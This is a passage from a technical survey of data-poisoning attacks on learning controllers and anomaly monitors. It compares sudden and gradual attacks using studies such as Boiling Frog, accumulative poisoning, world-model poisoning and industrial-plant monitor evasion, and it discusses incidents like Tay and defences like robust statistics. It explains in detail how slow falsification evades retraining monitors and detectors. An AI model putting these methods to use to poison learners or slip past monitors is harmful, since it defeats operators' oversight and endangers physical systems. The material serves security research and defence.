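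Early changes also affect which data the learner collects later. If the one-room controller always applies u = −2x, a room with A = 0.8 and B = 0.14 produces the same temperatures as one with A = 1.08 and B = 0.28, because A − 2B is 0.52 in both. If early false data doubled the learner's estimate of B, unaltered data collected under this controller could not correct the estimate unless something else made the heating vary. In the adaptive attack on the five-position row, the attacker used such feedback to lead the learner to the states that mattered to them.

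Continued learning can also help the defender, since a learner that favours recent data gradually forgets false data once they stop.

### Poisoning as a control problem

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treated the learner as a system that the attacker steers. The state consists of the learner's current parameters θ and the next true data point z. The attacker's input is the false point a that replaces z, and the learner's update rule plays the part that physics plays in a heated room. At each step the attacker pays

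λ × (distance of the model from the attacker's target) + (size of the change from z to a)

and tries to minimise the discounted sum of these costs. The weight λ sets how much the attacker cares about the target.

The attacker knows the update rule and all past data but not the distribution that future data come from. It therefore uses model predictive control, as in the Indiana house. Each time a data point arrives, the attacker estimates the distribution from the data so far and re-plans its next changes. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard proved that, when the data come from a finite set, the penalty for not knowing the distribution shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n after n samples.

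In the simplest test, the data formed two clusters centred at −1 and +1. The learner tracked two centres that started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3, away from the honest data. Over 500 points, the attacker's total cost was 3,643 with no attack and 3,372 for a greedy attacker, which minimised the cost of each step separately. The planning attacker reduced it to 1,265, close to the 1,256 achieved by an attacker who knew all the future data.

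A simplified version with one centre shows why the greedy attacker fails. Suppose the honest data average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the target is 3, and the learner moves its centre 1% of the way towards each new point. With λ = 10, as in the test, changing one point moves the centre so little that the greedy attacker limits its changes to about 0.18, and the centre settles at 1.18. The planning attacker accounts for each shift lasting many steps, which makes the shift worth about 50 times as much. It starts with a change of about 3 when the centre is at 2, then settles at changes of about 1.7, which hold the centre near 2.7.

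The planned attack is neither purely gradual nor one-shot, since it begins with large changes to the data and continues indefinitely with smaller ones. The smaller changes cannot become very small, because the learner's centre follows the average of recent data and older changes lose their effect. Keeping the centre 1.7 away from the value it would have without the attack requires keeping the recent data 1.7 away on average.

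Zhang, Zhu and Lessard ran no detector and represented the risk of getting caught only by a penalty on large changes. A CUSUM with a fixed reference, hourly readings and one false alarm a year would detect a steady change of 1.7 sd in about six hours. It would take about ten days to detect the greedy attacker's change of 0.18 sd, but that change also does little damage.

The same pattern appeared on ten real datasets, with a simple classifier and a clustering method as the learners. The greedy attack was barely better than no attack. On several datasets, the planned attacks left the attacker worse off than no attack for about the first 50 steps, then made up the loss later. When limited computing time cut the planning horizon from 80 steps to 20, the attacker's behaviour fell between greedy and planned.

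None of these learners controls anything, and the next data point does not depend on the current model. Someone planning an attack on a heating controller would also have to predict how the house responds.

### Preparing a model for one bad update

A gradual phase can also make a later one-shot attack more powerful. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, demonstrated this on image classifiers, which are not controllers but do keep learning from a stream. Each update changes the error on a set of test images (the loss) by approximately

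−β × (gradient of the test loss) · (gradient of the new batch's loss)

where β is the learning rate and the dot is an inner product. Normally the two gradients point in similar directions, so learning from a new batch reduces the test loss. During the preparation, the attacker uses mild falsification to move the model to a point where the two gradients oppose each other for one particular batch, the trigger. An ordinary update on that batch then damages the model.

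The main experiment used a network trained for 20,000 steps on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It simulated federated learning, in which many devices train on their own data and send only gradients to a server. The attacker falsified the gradients, and the server clipped them by scaling down any whose norm exceeded 10. A single poisoned batch reduced accuracy from 83.38% to 72.07%. After the attacker had prepared the network for 1,000 steps, accuracy was still 82.09%, but one update on an unaltered trigger batch reduced it to 27.66%.

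The comparison depends heavily on the clipping. The table lists the lowest accuracy after the trigger among the attack strengths Pang and colleagues tried.

| Largest gradient norm allowed | Single poisoned batch | Preparation, then an unaltered batch |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 10.18% | 11.17% |
| 10 | 70.16% | 21.17% |
| 1 | 83.14% | 61.87% |
| 0.1 | 83.66% | 76.55% |

Without clipping, one batch is enough to reduce the classifier to guessing, so preparation gives the attacker no advantage. Clipping makes the single batch nearly harmless, but the prepared attack still works, although it requires a thousand false updates instead of one. The strongest settings may also have reduced accuracy noticeably before the trigger arrived. Clipping also slows learning from genuine data.

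The damage was much smaller in a second simulation, where the attacker altered images instead of gradients, which is closer to falsifying sensor readings. When each pixel could change by up to a tenth of its range, a poisoned batch alone caused a drop of 2.86 percentage points, and a poisoned batch after preparation caused a drop of 11.04. Also raising the learner's momentum increased the drop to 11.99, but an attacker who can only falsify data could not change that training setting. In a separate series of runs, reducing the share of altered images in each batch from 100% to 10% reduced the drop from about 12 points to 6.

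Pang and colleagues assumed, realistically, that the operator watches accuracy and stops training if it falls too far. The preparation in the main experiment lowered accuracy by only 1.3 points. This monitor reacts too late to the trigger, and inspecting the trigger batch would reveal nothing because its data are clean. The operator could restore an earlier copy of the model, but a copy saved late in the preparation would probably still be sensitive to the same batch.

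They also ran four anomaly detectors on the altered images and plotted the average scores against the size of the change. Images from the preparation scored as less anomalous than images poisoned in the ordinary way with the same per-pixel limit. The tests used no alarm threshold, so they did not measure a detection rate.

A later study, *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), found the preparation easier to notice. It repeated the image attack on a classifier with 86.3% accuracy, which fell to 75.7% during the preparation and to 50.4% after the trigger. The training loss reached the monitor's limit after a single false batch.

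Zhu and colleagues also passed each incoming image through the current model and an older saved copy, and measured how much the two outputs differed. This revealed a trace that the attacker had not hidden. The attacker tunes each false image to the current model, so an older model tends to respond to it differently.

| Age of the saved copy | Network | Honest images | False images |
|---|---|---|---|
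| 4 epochs | ResNet | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| 28 epochs | ResNet | 0.73 | 4.02 |
| 4 epochs | VGG-11 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| 28 epochs | VGG-11 | 1.98 | 3.65 |

With a recent copy of the VGG-11 network, the false images looked more normal on average than the honest ones. The older copy separated the averages correctly, which is the same advantage that a fixed reference has over a moving baseline. Individual images may still overlap considerably.

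An attacker who knew about the check could make false images that passed it, but they did less damage. As Zhu and colleagues tightened this requirement, the drop at the trigger shrank from 30 points to 21, then 11, then 5.

### Falsifying rewards when the learner is unsure

In *When Critics Disagree*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) attacked a learner that controls a simulated radio transmitter. The transmitter shares a frequency band with licensed users, and its signal reflects off a panel of small elements to reach its receiver. At each step the controller chooses the transmission power and the phase shift of every element, and its reward is the data rate, log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio).

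The controller uses soft actor-critic, a reinforcement-learning method with two neural networks, called critics, that each estimate the value of an action. When the critics disagree strongly, the learner is uncertain, and one reward can shift its estimates a lot. The attacker reads both estimates and considers a step eligible for falsification if the critics' disagreement is in the top quarter of the last 200 steps. The attacker then chooses some of the eligible steps at random and subtracts a fixed amount from their rewards.

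In one comparison, the attacker subtracted 1.5 from the reward at half of the eligible steps, so about one reward in eight was false. This timed attack reduced the data rate more than an attack that changed every second reward on a fixed schedule. It apparently did so with about a quarter as many false rewards, although the size of the scheduled changes is unclear from the description. It also did more harm than an attack that acts when the learner explores most, mainly early in training. Increasing the panel from 6 to 16 elements substantially raised the data rate under honest training, but much of that gain disappeared under attack.

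Tashman and Cherkaoui averaged ten runs for each setting but plot the losses without giving figures for them. They also did not test falsifying every reward or falsifying rewards at random times, either of which would have shown how much of the damage came from the timing. In a task with no end, such as this one, subtracting the same amount from every reward lowers the value of all policies equally and leaves the best one unchanged. Subtracting it at random times does the same on average but adds noise.

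They describe the changes as minor and hard to detect but ran no detector. If the radio channels have an average power gain of 1, then ideal phases for 6 elements give a rate of roughly 11, and random phases give roughly 9. A change of 1.5 is then about an eighth of the reward, but more than half of the difference that the controller is trying to learn. The controller could also recompute every reward and spot each false one. Its records contain the channel measurements, the power and the phases, none of which the attacker alters, and together with the noise level these determine the data rate exactly.

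The attacker in *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), another wireless study, instead flips or shrinks the reward whenever the controller is performing well.

### Poisoning a learned simulator

Some controllers learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of actions, and use it to simulate possible actions and choose among them. This is model predictive control with a learned model in place of A and B. In *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning*, Hu, Sun and Zheng (2026) attacked such controllers on twelve simulated robot tasks.

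Each world model had trained on a million unaltered transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the resulting state. It then adapted to 5,000 new transitions, of which the attacker could alter 500. The attacker changed only the recorded resulting state, not the starting state, action or reward. The attack first searches for a world model that stays close to the true dynamics but leads to bad plans. It then alters the transitions so that ordinary training moves the victim's model toward that one, while keeping each change about as large as the victim model's typical prediction error.

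The controllers' total reward, or return, fell by 4% to 25%. In the table, deviation is the average difference between predicted and recorded states, relative to the size of the state. The last column gives the deviation after the poisoned model went into use.

| Task | Return, honest → poisoned | Deviation in the training data | Deviation in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, running | 637 → 478 | 0.051 → 0.052 | 0.052 → 0.064 |
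| Humanoid, walking | 868 → 775 | 0.090 → 0.090 | 0.092 → 0.110 |
| Cheetah, running | 838 → 806 | 0.028 → 0.034 | 0.026 → 0.036 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 → 1,641 | 0.080 → 0.081 | 0.080 → 0.171 |

The planned attack did not always do more damage than random changes. On the pushing task, random changes to the same share of transitions reduced the return further, to 1,476.

The deviation in the training data is an average over all 5,000 transitions, 90% of which are unaltered, so it can hide large deviations in the rest. For the cheetah, the average rose by 0.006, so the deviation of the altered 10% must have risen by about 0.06 on average, which is twice the normal level. For the dog, the same calculation gives a rise of only 0.01 for the altered transitions, compared with a normal level of 0.051, so that attack was inconspicuous by this measure.

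Hu and colleagues also ran a CUSUM on the size of the prediction errors in the new data, with thresholds set on honest recordings. On the pushing task, the detector scored 0.864 against an aggressive version of the attack, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest and poisoned data. At a threshold that flagged 6% of honest data, it caught 40% of this version. Against the more careful version used in the table, it scored 0.509 and caught 8%. On the walking task, it caught 10% with a 10% false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance.

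Unlike most of the other studies, this one tests a real detector and measures its false alarms, but the detector favors the attacker. It computes errors from the same pretrained model that the attacker used to choose the size of the changes, and it uses only the size of the errors, which the attack controls. Changes of about one typical error in a tenth of the data could still leave evidence in something other than the size of the errors. In the one-sensor calculation, altering 100 of 1,000 readings by 1 sd left about 7 nats of evidence, which would come to about 35 nats for 5,000 readings with the same fraction altered. That figure assumes every change points in one known direction. The false transitions point in different directions in a space with many dimensions, so a detector would have to discover the pattern first.

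A filter called TRIM, which repeatedly discards the transitions with the largest errors, worsened results on the walking task. Hu and colleagues suspect that it removed genuine transitions and kept false ones.

The basic attack leaves the starting states unchanged, so in a continuous recording it would also be caught by the check that exposes Digge and colleagues' attack on separately stored steps. Hu and colleagues therefore also tested a version that changes each result and the matching starting state together. With 5% of the transitions altered, this version reduced the walking return to 784, compared with 775 for the basic attack with 10% altered. The deviation in the data was 0.102, compared with 0.090 for honest data in the main experiment.

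Deviation in use gives a second chance to detect the poisoning, since it more than doubled on the pushing task. Hu and colleagues do not claim that the finished models look normal, but by the time the deviation appears, the controller is already acting on them. Each experiment covers a single round of adaptation, so it remains unknown whether small changes would accumulate over repeated rounds or whether honest data would cancel them out.

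### Spreading a fixed amount of falsification

Several recent studies vary how often and how strongly an attacker strikes, though mostly with learners that are not controllers. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, analysed models that learn from a sequence of datasets, called tasks, without access to earlier ones. They asked when the model's excess error still shrinks to zero as tasks accumulate. In a bounded attack, the attacker's allowance per task grows more slowly than the number of tasks.

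| Tasks falsified | Allowance per task | Changes average to zero | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share | Bounded | No | No guarantee possible |
| A constant share | Unbounded | Yes or no | No guarantee possible |
| A fixed number | Unbounded | Yes or no | Guaranteed, with a check on successive updates |
| A constant share | Bounded | Yes | Guaranteed |

A plain average illustrates the reason for the first row. If every task is shifted by 0.3, the average stays off by 0.3 no matter how many tasks arrive, but if one task is shifted by 30, the error is 0.03 after 1,000 tasks. A rare attack can still do lasting harm if its size grows with the number of tasks, so the learner needs the check to reject such attacks.

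In the theory of detection, a persistent small shift becomes more obvious as data accumulate because the operator has a fixed record of honest behaviour to compare against. Hu and Duan's learner has no such record, and a persistent shift in the tasks looks the same whether an attacker or a real change in the world caused it. This is why the first row seems to contradict the theory.

The check also has to distinguish a false task corrupting a good model from an honest task repairing a bad one, since either might cause a large update. Hu and Duan combine the two latest updates in a way that cancels the influence of everything earlier, so a large score must come from one of the last two tasks.

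Spreading false samples out can also make each one more effective. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports language-model experiments in which packing false samples more densely into training batches meant that more of them were needed for the same rate of success. The suggested explanation is that success depends on the number of updates on false data as well as the number of false samples, and dense packing results in fewer such updates.

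An attack on a single task can still succeed if the attacker controls enough of that task's data. In the image-classification experiments of *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025), falsifying one task damaged what the model had learned before it and what it learned afterwards. Falsifying 4% of all the data was much less effective than falsifying 5%. Milder corruption did less damage and was less likely to be detected.

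*Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is closer to the control setting. It fixes the total change and varies how the attacker distributes it, but the attack is on a stored dataset, so timing plays no role.

### The same detector for sudden and gradual changes

None of these simulations compares a one-shot attack with a gradual one against the same detector at the same false-alarm rate. Pang and colleagues compared two ways of altering images by the same amount. Hu, Sun and Zheng compared two strengths of attack on the same 500 transitions, so the falsification differed in size but not in timing.

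Experiments on natural drift compare sudden and gradual change without an attacker. In *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), the "controllers" are rules that decide when to repair an image classifier. The same monitor took 15 time steps to detect a sudden change in the images, 16 for a fast ramp and 19 for a slow one, so gradual change was only a little harder to notice. Recovery took 58 steps after the sudden change and 72 after the slow ramp.

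*When to Retrain* (2026) found a much larger problem with ADWIN, a detector that compares older and newer errors in a model's recent record. When the model updated after every sample, ADWIN triggered an average of only 1.1 retrainings under sudden drift and 0.96 under gradual drift, using 12% and 9% of the retraining budget. The updates kept the model's errors so steady that ADWIN detected hardly any change of either kind. When the model did not update, its errors visibly climbed, but ADWIN still used only 30% of the budget under gradual drift.

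A monitor that tracks an online controller's own prediction errors has the same weakness, because a controller that has adapted to false data predicts that data well. Unlike natural drift, an attacker can also tailor changes to the detector, as in the more careful attack on the pushing task.

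## Experiments on recorded traffic and plant data, and reported incidents

Operators often retrain the monitor that guards a learned controller on incoming data to keep up with genuine changes. An attacker who falsifies a signal can therefore poison the controller and the monitor with the same readings. If a heating controller and its monitor both learn from one thermometer, slowly falsifying its readings changes both how the controller heats and what the monitor accepts as normal.

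Two groups of researchers have attacked learned monitors using recorded data. One monitor watched a computer network and the other industrial plants run by conventional controllers, so neither group poisoned a controller and its monitor together. The experiments do show how much time and falsification it takes to mislead a monitor.

### A traffic monitor that retrains every week

In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues attacked a monitor for Abilene, a backbone network that served American universities. Traffic between its 12 hubs forms 144 flows, one for each pair of origin and destination. The monitor measures the traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week, and looks for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic to overwhelm it.

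The monitor uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most. Four directions capture most of the variation in Abilene's traffic. The monitor treats the part of each measurement along those directions as normal and raises an alarm when the remainder, the residual, is too large. Every week it recomputes the directions from the previous week's data, leaving out measurements that raised an alarm.

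Suppose a network has only two links, whose traffic always rises and falls together, each with a variance of 1. The main direction is the diagonal, and a flood of size δ on the second link alone leaves a residual of 0.71δ. If an attacker adds unrelated traffic with a variance of 2 to the second link, the main direction turns 22.5 degrees towards that link, and the same flood leaves a residual of only 0.38δ. Ordinary traffic also leaves residuals, which raises the alarm threshold.

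In Rubinstein and colleagues' attack, the attacker controls one hub and adds traffic, called chaff, to the flow that will later carry the flood. The attacker cannot remove traffic or falsify the network's reports. Constant chaff would achieve nothing because it adds no variance. Sending the same weekly total in only a tenth of the intervals adds a variance of nine times the square of the average amount per interval.

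The study compared three attackers. The first adds chaff at random times. The second can read the traffic on its own link and adds chaff only when that traffic is above average, adding more as the excess grows. The third sees every link and knows future traffic, which is unrealistic but shows the limit of the method. To score the attacks, the study simulated a flood on every flow in every five-minute interval of the following week, 290,304 floods in all. A monitor trained on clean data missed 3.67% of them.

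### One week against several

For the monitor, the one-week attack is a one-shot attack, because all the chaff enters a single retraining. When the chaff raised average traffic on the attacked links by 10%, the monitor missed 28% of floods if the attacker could see only its own link, and 38% if the attacker could see the whole network. When the chaff raised traffic by 30%, the attacker who could see the whole network escaped detection more than 90% of the time, though Rubinstein and colleagues thought operators would probably notice that much chaff.

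The gradual version, called Boiling Frog, starts with a little chaff and adds more each week. The tested schedules increased traffic on the attacked links by 1%, 2%, 5% or 15% from one week to the next. The final-week traffic level in the table is based on the assumption that this growth compounds from the first week.

| Schedule | Duration | Traffic above normal in the final week | Floods missed |
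|---|---|---|---|
| No chaff | – | 0% | 3.67% |
| One week | 1 week | 10% | 28% |
| One week | 1 week | about 18% | 50% |
| Boiling Frog, 5% a week | 3 weeks | about 16% | 50% |
| Boiling Frog, 15% a week | 3 weeks | about 52% | over 70% |

*Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, a short paper on the same work, describes the slow schedule as a large saving in chaff for a moderately longer attack. The slow schedule does have a smaller weekly increase, 5% instead of 18%. But if the growth compounds, the chaff over the three weeks adds up to about 31% of a normal week's traffic, which is more than the one-week attack uses, and the final level is nearly the same.

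Smaller steps matter because the monitor filters its own training data. When the chaff grew by 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the monitor rejected only about 5% of it throughout. With 15% growth, it rejected a relatively high share at first, but after about a month the accumulated poison had distorted the monitor so much that rejections fell to the same level. Rubinstein and colleagues concluded that growth of 2% to 5% a week could seriously damage the monitor without being detected.

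The comparison between the two schedules is not exact because the one-week attack used recorded Abilene traffic, while the Boiling Frog tests used synthetic traffic that followed the same pattern every week. Six months of real recordings were available, but the traffic changed so much that the monitor performed inconsistently from week to week even without an attack. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that steady traffic should be the easy case for the monitor, so its failure there is strong evidence against it. Steady traffic is also the easy case for a second monitor with a fixed reference, which would measure a 16% rise over the original level. On the real network, that monitor would have had to distinguish the rise from months of ordinary change.

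Even after a successful poisoning attack, the flood that follows may set off an alarm. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that an attacker with a 28% chance of escaping detection can keep trying. If the tries were independent, the attacker would set off about 2.6 alarms on average before the first success.

The one-week attack also did damage to the monitor that a new threshold could not repair. With 20% more traffic, the monitor ranked floods above ordinary traffic barely better than chance. Detections and false alarms fell together, so an operator would have seen fewer alarms. Kloft and Laskov's defence would not have triggered, because it reloads an earlier state when false alarms become too frequent.

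An earlier summary of the work, *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008), reported a slightly lower evasion rate of 24% for a one-week attack that added 10% more traffic. It also reported that using more than four directions did not protect the monitor.

### A monitor that ignores extremes

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, ANTIDOTE, replaces the variance with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the distances between each value and the median of the data. The values 8, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11 and 12 have a standard deviation of 1.3 and a MAD of 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 100, the standard deviation rises to 34, but the MAD is still 1.

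ANTIDOTE searches for the directions in which the data have the largest median absolute deviation (MAD). It sets its alarm threshold from the median and MAD of the residuals, using a Laplace distribution, which allows for more large values than a normal distribution. Rubinstein and colleagues found that a threshold based on the normal distribution badly underestimated the spread of ANTIDOTE's residuals.

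In one illustration, the all-seeing attacker poisoned the data at a level of 35%. The main direction that PCA found turned sharply towards the target flow, while ANTIDOTE's moved noticeably less. Across the reported experiments, ANTIDOTE made it much harder for attackers to escape detection, rejected more of the poisoned data and protected nearly every flow. On clean data it performed almost as well as PCA.

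The median absolute deviation (MAD) resists a minority of extreme values, but not an attacker who shifts most readings slightly, since this creates no extremes. ANTIDOTE also retrains every week, so its reference still moves. Its advantage against a gradual attack therefore depends on rejecting enough chaff each week to keep the next week's monitor from accepting more.

### Neural monitors on plant data

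Kravchik, Shabtai and their colleagues studied monitors for industrial plants, where small computers read sensors and operate pumps and valves. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) explain that an attacker has reason to poison a neural monitor first, because someone who controls only a few sensors may find it very hard to cause serious physical damage while evading the monitor.

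Their monitor is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a short stretch of readings into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. Because it learns from normal data, it rebuilds normal readings well and unusual ones badly. It raises an alarm when the rebuilding error stays above a threshold for several readings in a row. The operators retrain it only on new data that raised no alarm. A large burst of false readings would never reach the training set, so the attacker has to make changes gradually.

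The attacker falsifies one sensor and knows the monitor completely. The goal is to make the monitor accept one particular later attack, such as reporting a low water level while a tank overflows. Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors*, tested two ways to choose the false samples:

- Interpolation moves the false signal part of the way from normal towards the planned attack. If the monitor would raise an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller step. Otherwise the sample enters the training data, and the next one starts from there.
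- Back-gradient optimisation runs the monitor's training backwards to calculate how each change to a false sample would affect the error on the planned attack. The attacker then changes the sample in the direction that reduces that error most.

The first experiments used artificial wave-shaped signals and a training set equal in length to ten false samples. In many tests, the attacker needed several times as much false data as the original training set. For a monitor that examined 12 readings at a time, interpolation needed 106 false samples to hide a change of half the signal's normal range. Back-gradient optimisation hid a change of nine-tenths of the range with 26. Some smaller changes took fewer than ten.

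The attacks on plant data often needed much less. The main dataset came from SWaT, a small water-treatment plant that the Singapore University of Technology and Design built for security research. It contains 51 signals, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days of attacks. Kravchik and colleagues chose seven attacks that falsified a tank's level sensor.

When the monitor examined two readings at a time, interpolation hid all seven attacks with 1 to 11 false samples each. When it examined 30 at a time, six of the seven still succeeded, with 5 to 39 samples. The seventh, which lowered the reported level by a millimetre every second, failed under a strict threshold. Under the normal threshold, it needed only one or two samples because it already looked almost normal. Results on two water-distribution datasets, one simulated, were broadly similar, although one attack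 needed 135 samples with the back-gradient method.

These results reversed the conclusion of *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020), which reported that the monitor resisted poisoning for all ten relevant SWaT attacks and suggested that monitors of physical systems were more robust than image or malware classifiers. One reason for caution about the later successes is that each monitor modelled only three or four of the plant's 51 signals. A monitor of all 51 would have had more unfalsified readings to compare with the false one.

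### A plant that reacts

Recorded data cannot show how a working plant reacts to a false reading, so Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard model of a chemical plant with 41 measurements and 20 controllers. They judged experiments on real equipment too costly and too dangerous, because thousands of runs could cause overheating or overflows.

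In one scenario, the attacker falsifies readings to show too much liquid flowing out of a separator tank, so the controller closes the valve and liquid builds up. When the false readings stop, the controller detects too little flow and opens the valve wide. The resulting surge forces a different part of the plant to shut down.

Poisoning the monitor beforehand removed most or all of the alerts. The few that remained came just before the shutdown, too late to help.

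| Falsified reading during the attack | False samples beforehand | Alerts without poisoning | Alerts after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed of a raw material, too high | 11 | 276 | 0 |
| Separator outflow, too high | 5 | 349 | 71 |
| Separator outflow, too low | 4 | 73 | 0 |
| Separator outflow, stuck at one value | 4 | 133 | 0 |

The attacks needed few samples but a lot of preparation. A false sample can shut the plant down before the attack is ready, and it changes other signals that the monitor checks. In one test, four false samples within 63 simulated hours made shutdowns more frequent at every attack strength. Kravchik and colleagues had to train separate models to predict how the plant would respond and when it would shut down. Back-gradient optimisation was too erratic to use on the running simulation, so all four successful attacks used interpolation.

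The attacker also needed to know the monitor well. The poisoned samples failed in every test when the operator used a convolutional network instead of the design the attacker expected, although they did reduce that network's error on the planned attack. Samples prepared for a monitor that examined short stretches of data usually worked against one that examined longer stretches, but not the reverse.

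The attack needed more false samples, or failed altogether, when the detector used a lower threshold or examined longer stretches of readings. On SWaT, the threshold could fall to a quarter of its normal value without causing false alarms. Combining a monitor that examined 2 readings with one that examined 22 was more effective than using either alone. For one attack, the number of false samples required rose from 8 or 5 with a single monitor to 62 with both.

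### Whether a longer attack is easier to notice

Kravchik and colleagues argue that an attacker with unlimited time could make the monitor accept almost anything. They consider such attacks usually impractical, because natural drift would undo the poisoning and a human operator would be more likely to notice a long attack. They stopped each search after 300 rounds for this reason and to save computing time.

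Rubinstein and colleagues argue, seemingly to the contrary, that poisoning slowly reduces the chance of detection. Both arguments can be right, because a monitor that retrains every week compares today's data with last week's, while a person may remember how the plant ran last year. Neither group tested people, however, and an operator who has grown used to a slowly changing signal might be no better than a moving baseline at noticing the change.

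### Why one monitor gave way in weeks and the other resisted longer

The two groups measured success differently. Rubinstein and colleagues counted the share of floods that escaped, so an attack could succeed half the time. On artificial and recorded signals, Kravchik and colleagues counted poisoning as successful only if the monitor missed one chosen attack entirely and raised no false alarms. In the simulated plant, they also accepted alerts right before the shutdown. Both of Kravchik and colleagues' standards demand more than an even chance of escape, so they would make poisoning look harder even if the monitors were equally weak.

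PCA responds to any extra variance that chaff adds along a flow, whatever its pattern, but the autoencoder is poisoned only if it learns a particular false pattern while still reconstructing normal signals accurately. The autoencoder's last layer also cannot produce values outside a fixed range, so it could never learn to accept some false readings.

The retraining methods explain much of the difference in time. The traffic monitor retrains from scratch each week. Earlier data affects it only through the choice of which measurements to exclude, so honest data from previous months does not dilute three weeks of chaff. The plant monitor continues from its existing state and mixes each false sample with recent clean data. When Kravchik and colleagues mixed old and new data at random instead, the attacker needed more false samples. The monitor also has to train on each false sample before the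 attacker can safely take the next step. If the plant retrained weekly, as the Abilene traffic monitor did, an attack that needed 106 samples would take about two years.

Physical constraints favour the network attacker too. Chaff is real traffic, so the monitor's measurements are true, the links agree with each other, and a second meter would confirm the readings. In a plant, a false level reading disagrees with the flows in and out of the tank, unless the controllers react to it and move the real plant, which risks an early shutdown. Water and chemicals also impose limits that data traffic does not, such as how fast a tank can fill through its pipes.

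For a home-heating controller, the most similar experiment depends on the method of attack. Someone who falsifies the thermometer has the same problem as the plant attacker, because the power meter and the weather may contradict the reading. Someone who opens a window every night changes the real temperature, as chaff changes real traffic, so comparing the thermometer with a second one would not expose the attack.

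### Incidents outside the laboratory

The best-known case in which outsiders shaped a deployed system's behaviour is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users sent it many racist and abusive messages, and it soon posted similar ones. Microsoft withdrew it after about 16 hours and blamed a coordinated attack. The attack came in a burst, and people noticed it quickly because Tay's posts were public. Tay is only partly a case of poisoning, because some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated users' words on request.

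Spam filters are a more regular target because they train on users' "not spam" reports, and spammers can open accounts and send false ones. In 2018, Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote that spammers had made at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as legitimate. These attempts were also bursts, and a sudden rise in reports is easy to see in a daily count. A spammer who sent a few false reports a day from many accounts would cause no such rise.

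Barreno, Nelson and colleagues studied the same weakness in an experiment. They used SpamBayes, a popular statistical spam filter, to illustrate how their classification of attacks could guide an attacker.

Events that are not attacks can also corrupt a monitor. Ringberg and colleagues, whose work Rubinstein and colleagues discuss, found that network outages could distort the PCA monitor's model of normal traffic.

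Kravchik and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the malware that damaged nuclear centrifuges in Iran, as an example of a stealthy attack. It altered the commands sent to the centrifuges and hid the effects from the operators. Security researchers identified it in 2010, at least a year after it had begun to spread. Stuxnet did not poison any training data, because the centrifuge controllers followed fixed programs, but it shows that an attacker can keep falsifying the readings in a real plant for a long time.

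None of the poisoning studies discussed so far documents an attack on a learned controller in service, so they provide no confirmed case comparable to Tay. Attackers may have had few targets, since trials of learned controllers in real buildings are still rare.

### Why the record favours bursts

Tay and the Gmail attempts were both bursts, but they are weak evidence of how common gradual attacks are. Suppose attackers carried out 100 bursts and 400 gradual attacks, and operators noticed 80% of the bursts and 5% of the gradual attacks. The public record would contain 80 bursts and 20 gradual attacks, so 80% of known incidents would be bursts even though only 20% of attacks were.

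The real detection rates are unknown, and the bias may be stronger for controllers than for chatbots. Anyone could read Tay's posts, while a heating controller that wastes 5% more energy each winter only raises the bill slightly. Its owner might blame the weather, an ageing heat pump or controller drift of the kind Mulayim and colleagues saw in Indiana. Even an operator who suspected an attack might have no clean data from before it began, and companies have little reason to publish a suspicion.

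The lack of reported gradual attacks, however, does not imply that many have gone undetected. Bursts may be more common because they are easier to carry out. Sending abusive messages to a chatbot takes no special knowledge, while Kravchik and colleagues' attacker needed full knowledge of the monitor, control of a sensor and a way to predict the plant's response. A slow attack also requires access for weeks or months, and it can fail without anyone noticing if the operator replaces a sensor or changes the retraining schedule.

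Operators who keep their raw data could look for past attacks. They could train a monitor on records from a year ago and run it on today's signals to see how far normal behaviour has changed, much as Zhu and colleagues used older saved copies to expose false images. On Abilene, where traffic changed a lot within six months, this search would have found many changes that no attacker caused.

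## Trials of detection and robust learning against both kinds of attack

An operator can tell from old records that a signal has changed, but by then the controller may have learned from it. A defence has to limit the effect of false data. Most defences work better against either large, sudden falsification or small, persistent falsification, and few trials cover both.

### Limiting the influence of each sample

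Trimming discards a fixed share of the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the averaging example, 100 false readings at 11 standard deviations (sd) moved the average of 1,000 clean ones from 0 to 1 sd. If the learner drops the highest 10% and the lowest 10% of the 1,100 readings, it removes every false one and the average moves only to 0.18 sd. The average still moves because the learner also drops 110 clean readings from the bottom but only 10 from the top. With trimming, false readings at 1,000 sd would have the same effect as those at 11.

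Now suppose the attacker adds 0.18 sd to each of the 1,000 clean readings instead of inventing new ones. The trimmed average again moves by 0.18 sd. The order of the readings doesn't change, so trimming removes the same readings as it would without an attack. The median has the same weakness, and so does clipping, which pulls extreme values in to a limit. All three methods work when false values differ clearly from clean ones.

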